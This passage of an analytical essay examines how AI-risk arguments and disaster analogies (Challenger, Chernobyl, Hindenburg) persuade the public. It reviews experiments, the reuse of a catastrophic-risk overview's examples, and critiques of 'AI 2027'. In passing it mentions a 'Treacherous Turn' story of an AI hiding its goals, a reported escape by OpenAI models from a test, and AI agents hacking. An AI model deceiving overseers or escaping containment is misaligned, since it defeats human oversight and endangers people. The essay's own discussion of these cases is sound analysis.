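| Policy support: science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Policy support: satellites | 0.54 | 0.67 |

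The personal stories made both issues feel closer by about the same amount, but policy support rose much more for satellite security, a difference that measuring closeness alone would not have shown. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellites are a less divisive subject. They also changed the policy questions between the experiments, which could explain some of the difference. Neither experiment was about AI risk.

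In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that might get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes and surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and existential risk was the weakest theme overall.

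Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so people may find the danger in "Bioterrorism" easier to act on than the one in "Treacherous Turn". Vivid messages did not always do well. A line from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the average for the mental health theme.

Because people had to choose between messages, the survey shows only which ones they preferred. Even the least popular message might persuade many people who would otherwise have heard nothing. Choosing a message is also much easier than contacting a politician.

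Trippenbach and colleagues think that warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. They credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with influencing public opinion, and think it worked because viewers already knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, knowing about a real disaster could make an invented story more effective, which is a good reason to test the two together.

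Writing about an arms race could have unwanted effects. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults. Only 39 percent supported developing AI weapons, but support rose to 53 percent if another country was working on them. This is the security dilemma at the level of public opinion, and some readers of the overview's chapter on the AI race might likewise conclude that their own country should go faster.

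A warning about war might prevent that reaction. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. They told all participants that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read that America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk or one from Stephen Hawking about the good of all people.

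Only the version with Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 percent. The version with Hawking also warned of war, so the result may have depended on the speaker, the wording or chance. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the idea of a race, because the control group had heard about the race too.

In a pilot experiment with 42 members of a chat channel for LessWrong, an online forum, an invented crisis made readers more hopeful about cooperation between the United States and China. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports that about half of the participants first imagined being the American president. China was about to give a self-improving AI control of its military, and the president's advisers recommended an immediate attack. Of those who read this, 38 percent authorised the attack. Even so, their estimates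 of the chance that the two countries would cooperate in various ways, such as by inspecting each other's laboratories, were 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the other group's. With so few people, the result could easily disappear in a larger experiment.

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found that people supported AI less after reading a text that presented it as a Pandora's box than after reading one that presented it as social progress. Pictures of menacing AIs from films had no effect on their own, but pictures did make a difference when combined with the texts.

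### Stories compared with other messages

Research on other subjects helps to explain why a text about AI risk often has more effect than no text, while different texts about AI risk have similar effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuasive writers face, including whether to tell a story. Two versions of a message usually differed in persuasiveness by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the better version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 56 percent of the time.

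The version that did better on average did not do so reliably, either. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated the range of results to expect from a new study, and that range typically included results in the opposite direction. They stress that this doesn't make persuasion useless, because two versions can both work well and differ very little.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared anecdotes with statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when the threat was severe, concerned health or affected people personally, while statistics were more persuasive when it was mild or affected others. It isn't clear which result applies to AI, because extinction would be as severe as a threat can be, but many people don't feel that it concerns them much.

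Whether stories or statistics persuade more may also depend on the outcome measured. *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025) reports that narratives increase both perceived risk and the intention to act, while the effect of statistics depends more on the circumstances. *Effects of Statistical and Narrative Health Claims on Consumer Food Product Evaluation* cites earlier research in which statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and narratives had more influence on intentions. A story might therefore get people to sign a petition without changing their beliefs much.

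These comparisons apply poorly to the overview's stories, because there are no statistics on AI catastrophes for a writer to use instead. They apply better to its historical cases, since industries such as spaceflight and aviation keep accident records. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* describes an experiment in which everyone saw statistics on how well vitamin B-12 injections worked, and some people also read about a patient. Reading about a bad experience made people more likely to discount the statistics, but reading about a good one made no clear difference. Similarly, someone who knows how rarely rockets fail might still give the Challenger disaster too much weight.

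### The missing experiment

In a direct test, researchers would take one argument from the overview, such as the claim that an AI company might release a dangerous system despite warnings from its own staff. They would randomly give each reader one of four versions of the argument.

| | Without a story | With a story |
|---|---|---|
| Without a disaster | The argument alone | The argument and "Weak Safety Culture" |
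| With a disaster | The argument and Challenger | The argument, Challenger and "Weak Safety Culture" |

All four groups would read the same argument, with neutral text added where needed to make the readings equal in length. This would separate the effect of an example from the effect of extra reading. A fifth group would read about something unrelated, so that the researchers could measure the effect of the argument alone. They could question only half of the participants beforehand, as Alexander did, because the earlier questions might prompt people to change their answers.

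Everyone would then answer separate questions on each of the four outcomes. Concern is the easiest to measure. To measure willingness to act, the researchers could offer a real petition, as Hoes and Gilardi did in one of their experiments.

Testing comprehension requires questions with right answers. For example, a survey could ask readers which step in the argument would fail if a company's risk officer had the power to block a release, or whether the Challenger disaster shows that an AI accident could kill millions of people. Challenger doesn't show that, and a reader who thinks it does has misunderstood the analogy, however worried they are.

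The experiment should also test calibration. Someone is well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Researchers can't check estimates of human extinction this way, but they can check related judgements, such as how often space shuttle missions ended in disaster. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1.5 percent. Participants could estimate that rate after reading the text. If the Challenger group gave much higher answers than the others, the example would have distorted their sense of how common such accidents are.

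Readers could also make forecasts about the coming year, such as whether a leading AI company will publicly delay a model for safety reasons. A standard way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event didn't happen, a forecast of 30 percent would score 0.09 and a forecast of 70 percent would score 0.49. Researchers could learn very little from one event, so each reader would need to answer perhaps 20 such questions. The researchers could also ask for the probability of a whole story and of one of its steps, to catch readers who violate the conjunction rule by rating the story as more likely than the step.

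The experiment would have to be much larger than Wilson's or Field's. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, researchers need about

2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

people in each group. For a difference of 0.2, that is 392 per group, or 784 people to compare everyone who read the story with everyone who didn't. It would take about four times as many, or roughly 3,100, to detect an equally large difference between the story's effect with Challenger and its effect without it. The fifth group would add several hundred more. This is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for one of their experiments.

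Testing one disaster and one story would not be enough, because another pair might give the opposite result. The researchers could repeat the experiment with Petrov's false alarm and "Automated Warfare", and question participants again a month later. They could also add a version that pairs Challenger with a rushed project that ended safely, as Chris Leong's suggestion about rival analogies implies. If that version improved comprehension and calibration but caused less alarm, writers would have to choose between those improvements and greater alarm.

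## How the examples were reused and criticised

Nobody has run that experiment, so the best available evidence of how people understood the overview's examples is how they reused them. Campaigners and teachers mostly shortened the examples and often dropped the qualifications.

### Shorter versions

The authors first reprinted the paper as a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, which lists the series as *Catastrophic Risks From AI*. It began on 22 June 2023 with *Catastrophic Risks from AI #1* (Dan H, 2023), which Hendrycks posted under his forum name. The posts kept the paper's wording, but in a later summary the authors cut the submarine story to a couple of sentences, saying that the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov "vetoed" the decision. In the full paper, Arkhipov talks the captain down, which is closer to what the witnesses remember.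 A veto implies that the captain had decided to launch and that Arkhipov had the formal power to stop him, and the testimony doesn't establish either.

On a page of catastrophic scenarios published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, Eisenpress called the overview an academic survey and gave a page number for each story, from "Bioterrorism" on page 11 to "Treacherous Turn" on page 41. The page numbers make the stories easy to find, but anyone who turns directly to page 41 misses the explanation of why a system might hide its goals, which the story is supposed to illustrate.

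The institute's page also uses two of the overview's examples. It puts the drug-discovery experiment under the heading "Bio-weapons", although the system designed toxic chemicals, not pathogens. It quotes someone on the 2010 flash crash but doesn't mention the market's quick recovery, which Hendrycks and colleagues had noted.

### A question with a model answer

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, reuses two of the disasters in the model answer to a review question for *Organizational Risks*. The question asks for two examples showing that catastrophic accidents can happen without competitive pressure or malicious intent. The answer gives Challenger, which it says was "caused by organizational negligence, not competition", and Chernobyl, which it attributes to poor safety protocols and an ill-prepared crew.

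The 2023 paper used Challenger mainly to illustrate that expertise and good intentions don't prevent accidents. The model answer presents it as a settled example of a disaster with a single cause. A student who wrote that NASA was competing with Ariane for satellite launches would presumably lose the mark, even though that answer is better informed.

"Negligence" is also a disputed description. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Vaughan's book, in which she concluded that most of the managers had followed NASA's rules. For Chernobyl they cite INSAG-7, the report that moved much of the blame from the crew to the reactor's designers, and their paper mentions design flaws. The model answer in Hendrycks's book leaves out the reactor, so students learn roughly the explanation that the Soviet government gave in 1986.

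A model answer has to be short, so some loss of detail was inevitable, but the wording of the question makes the problem worse. Students have to give examples that "show" the claim, which presupposes that the claim is true of those examples. They would learn more if they had to say what they would need to know about NASA's customers before ruling out competition.

### What readers wrote about the overview

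Few published comments discuss the overview's disasters and stories. One reader of the summary objected instead to the comparison with evolution, arguing that AI systems don't mutate. The reader thought rivalry among people was a better model because it brings the ambitious and ruthless to the top. The objection doesn't quite work, since Lewontin's conditions require only that individuals differ and pass on their differences, however these arise.

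The most relevant academic criticism is in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which opens with Feynman's demonstration at the Challenger hearings, then argues that the real cause of the accident lay much deeper than a failed component. It criticises people who treat AI as so new that they must reinvent safety, citing a 2021 paper led by Hendrycks as an example. It also argues that discussions of existential risk ignore the lessons of safety science.

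That complaint fits the 2023 overview badly, since it relies on Perrow, Vaughan and the research on high reliability organisations. Both papers use Challenger to argue that safety depends on organisations as well as components. They disagree about how many new problems AI poses for safety science, which the Challenger example can't resolve.

Later papers also cite sources on historical disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspections of AI companies, cites Vaughan's book and the World Nuclear Association's account of Chernobyl. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites both the IAEA's page on Chernobyl and "AI 2027". Writers have therefore continued to pair real disasters with invented futures, although these citations are not evidence that the 2023 overview started the practice.

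### "Chernobyl moment"

Chernobyl has also become a slogan, probably independently of the overview. In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*. The commentary warns that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust, stall innovation and leave the United States behind its competitors. It calls for the government to prevent such a disaster, and opposes both dismantling the US AI Safety Institute and heavy regulation based on speculative fears.

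CNAS draws its evidence from the history of nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported expanding it in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds were opposed. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. It adds that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it.

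Those figures probably exaggerate the effect of the accidents. American utilities' orders for reactors peaked in 1973 and had collapsed by 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and reactors were getting more expensive. Even so, Three Mile Island clearly damaged the industry's reputation with no confirmed deaths from radiation, so an accident can be a "Chernobyl moment" in this sense without killing anyone.

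Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* described reporting by The Economist in March 2026 that AI industry leaders feared their technology would be implicated in a Chernobyl-style disaster. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, instead cited the Hindenburg disaster, which he said had destroyed global interest in airships. He said AI faced a real risk of a similar moment.

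The Hindenburg burned in 1937, killing 36 people, but airships were already losing to aeroplanes, which began carrying passengers across the Atlantic two years later. This is another case of selection on the outcome, since anyone looking for technologies that a disaster ruined will find airships and reactors, but other technologies survived. The shuttle flew again in 1988 and continued until 2011, airlines still fly the 737 MAX, and companies kept making pesticides after Bhopal. Survival may depend on how easily customers can switch to something else. Utilities could burn coal instead of uranium, but a company that had built its work around AI might find it much harder to go back.

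The public also has to know that AI was responsible for a disaster, or even a large number of deaths can't turn people against it. At Chernobyl, there was no doubt that the reactor had exploded. By contrast, Tangermann writes that the US military killed more than 160 people when it blew up an Iranian elementary school, and that it refused to say whether it had used AI to plan the strike.

Some people use the slogan in an almost hopeful sense. Stuart Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that one AI chief executive had privately described a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Open Forum's *Could Asimov's laws avoid an AI Chernobyl?* (2026) also describes a hypothetical disaster that makes people realise, too late, that they should have agreed on shared rules.

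Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in November 2026 that "we'll see Chernobyl" that year or the next. He meant an AI-powered attack on energy systems that cuts off power or brings down the financial system for a long time, according to *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026). Hinton thought people could recover from it and that it might make world leaders other than Donald Trump pay attention.

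| Source | What "Chernobyl" refers to | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An accident caused by an organisation's own failings | Deaths and contamination |
| CNAS | A disaster that destroys public trust | America falls behind in AI |
| Executives, as Tangermann reports | A disaster linked to their products | The public turns against AI |
| An unnamed executive, quoted by Russell to NDTV | A disaster bad enough to shock governments | Regulation |
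| Hinton, as Landymore reports | A long blackout that people recover from | Leaders pay attention |

The first meaning is still in use. *Boją się katastrofy AI. Mówią o "momencie Czarnobyla"* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that researchers in the United States and China think the world must avoid an AI version of Chernobyl. But someone who wants to avoid a "Chernobyl moment" may now be worried about the victims, the industry or both. These concerns can require different policies. Better testing would help with either, while keeping an accident secret might protect the industry but would put more people in danger.

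The history of Chernobyl only partly supports the idea that a disaster forces governments to act. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Soviet engineers also modified the other reactors of the same design, the RBMK. But the Chernobyl plant kept generating electricity until its last reactor closed in December 2000. Waiting for an AI disaster to produce good rules is also a bad plan if the first serious one might be impossible to recover from.

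Headlines can blur the distinction between a disaster that people recover from and the end of humanity. In *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy (2026) also asked Hinton whether AI might exterminate humanity, and he said there was "a significant chance of that". Evidence that AI could cause a temporary blackout would not be enough to establish that it could exterminate humanity.

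After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test, a CNAS commentary used a milder phrase, calling the incident a "warning shot".

### How a comparison can steer policy

*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 ways in which people describe AI, including as a brain, an alien, a slave, a new kind of electricity and a strategic asset like nuclear weapons. Space shuttles and reactor accidents are not on the list. Maas was collecting descriptions of AI itself, whereas the Challenger comparison is mostly about the people who make AI.

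Maas argues that a comparison can affect policy at five stages, by influencing what engineers build, which experts study the results, which problems reach politicians, what remedies they consider, and how courts apply the law. For example, describing AI systems as "products" suggests that product safety law can deal with them. Regulators who accept this may overlook dangers that arise during development, before there is a product to sell. In another of his examples, given in The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, the US military's talk of "cyberspace" as a place, like land or sea, helped to justify its role in computer security and the creation of a new command.

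Metaphors have a limited effect on readers' opinions. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people read a description of crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". The beast group was more likely to recommend tougher policing, but most of the virus group recommended it too. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments and found no effect of the metaphor, though the original researchers later reported new evidence of an effect.

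Maas also writes that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable when regulators use a metaphor to decide where to look, but too generous when an analogy is offered as evidence, which was the use Barnett criticised.

The arms race comparison can obscure the option of domestic regulation. Fortune (2026) reports Russell's view that the head of every main AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do so alone, because competitors would take over and investors would demand a new chief executive. The language comes from the Cold War, when no government had authority over the two superpowers. Congress, however, could impose the same limit on all American AI companies without a treaty, although that limit would not bind companies in China.

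Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who has worked on the safety of nuclear plants, argued in TIME in October 2023 that AI companies compare their technology to nuclear weapons but reject the kind of regulation that the nuclear industry has to accept. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. The week before, he had said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's planned AI law, though he soon withdrew the threat.

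Nuclear regulators can refuse to license a plant until its operator has shown that the plant is safe. If AI is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, it is hard to see why its developers should have to prove less than the owner of a power station. A company could reply that it was comparing only the size of the danger, and that reactor licensing would suit software badly. But it would then need to propose an alternative that was about as strict.

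Khlaaf identifies an inconsistency, but the mistake could be either in a company's claims about the danger or in its resistance to the rules. The argument also doesn't apply equally to everyone who uses the comparison. Hendrycks and his co-authors want developers to provide positive evidence of safety before training a system, and by late 2026 Amodei was proposing laws that would require independent testing.

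Other critics think the warnings serve a commercial purpose. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points out that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of catastrophes, while AI executives draw attention to the danger of AI catastrophes and away from present harms. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that companies such as Anthropic warn about AI and then raise tens of billions of dollars.

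Executives' fear of a Chernobyl moment complicates this theory but doesn't refute it. Investors can also take a warning that AI might one day be powerful enough to destroy humanity as a sign that it will be very powerful, but a blackout caused by a current model would bring lawsuits. An executive could sincerely fear both and still find human extinction much easier to talk about. Even if such warnings help sales, they can still be true.

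### Reviews of "AI 2027"

Longer scenarios have attracted far more criticism than the overview's five stories. People were often kinder to the story in "AI 2027" than to the forecasts behind it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it, saying that nobody can see the future but that such a scenario can help people notice important questions. The overview gives a similar purpose for its own stories.

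Ali Farhadi, who led the Allen Institute for AI, told The New York Times that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a more detailed criticism. He showed that one of the growth curves in the forecasting model would reach superhuman coding within a few years almost regardless of where it started. He strongly objected to combining rough models with speculative stories and presenting the result as rigorous research, though he had no objection to either on its own. The forecasters accepted some of his corrections.

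Titotal's complaint is a good one because combining graphs with a plot can make each look better than it is. The graphs make the plot look like the output of a calculation, and the plot gives readers a reason to care about graphs they probably won't check. But the forecasts also gave him specific mathematics to correct, which "Treacherous Turn" did not.

In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, said in an interview that he had read the scenario.

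### Reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Even some readers who share Yudkowsky and Soares's fears found the story of Sable unconvincing. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", wrote that it sounded like unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. He wasn't sure whether the writing was at fault or whether his assumptions differed from Yudkowsky and Soares's. Sable becomes dangerous after a sudden leap in ability, while the AI systems in "AI 2027" improve in stages.

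The philosopher Will MacAskill also takes the risk from AI seriously, but he found the book disappointing. He thought it relied on a weak analogy with evolution and on an unstated assumption that progress would suddenly jump. The same jump makes the Sable story dramatic, and the assumption is easier to notice in a plot where everything changes overnight than in a general argument about superintelligence.

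Steven Levy of WIRED felt the authors' scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but admitted he couldn't be sure they were wrong. His reaction suggests that a vivid story can make a danger seem less likely, and that a reader can notice this effect and try to correct for it.

The most hostile response, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), concerned evidence. In it, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, answered critics who say their business will destroy the world. The founders complained that there was no standard argument to respond to. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the demand to count only empirical evidence.

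The reader had a point, since people often accept good arguments about events nobody has observed. But Barnett and colleagues were right to want a way to tell whether the theory is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares make this harder because they don't commit to the details of their plot, so someone who finds Sable ridiculous hasn't refuted their argument.

Attention to these works fluctuated. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) introduced an interview with Soares by remarking that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. By November, Hinton was giving interviews about an AI Chernobyl, citing that summer's hacking by AI agents as his main recent evidence.
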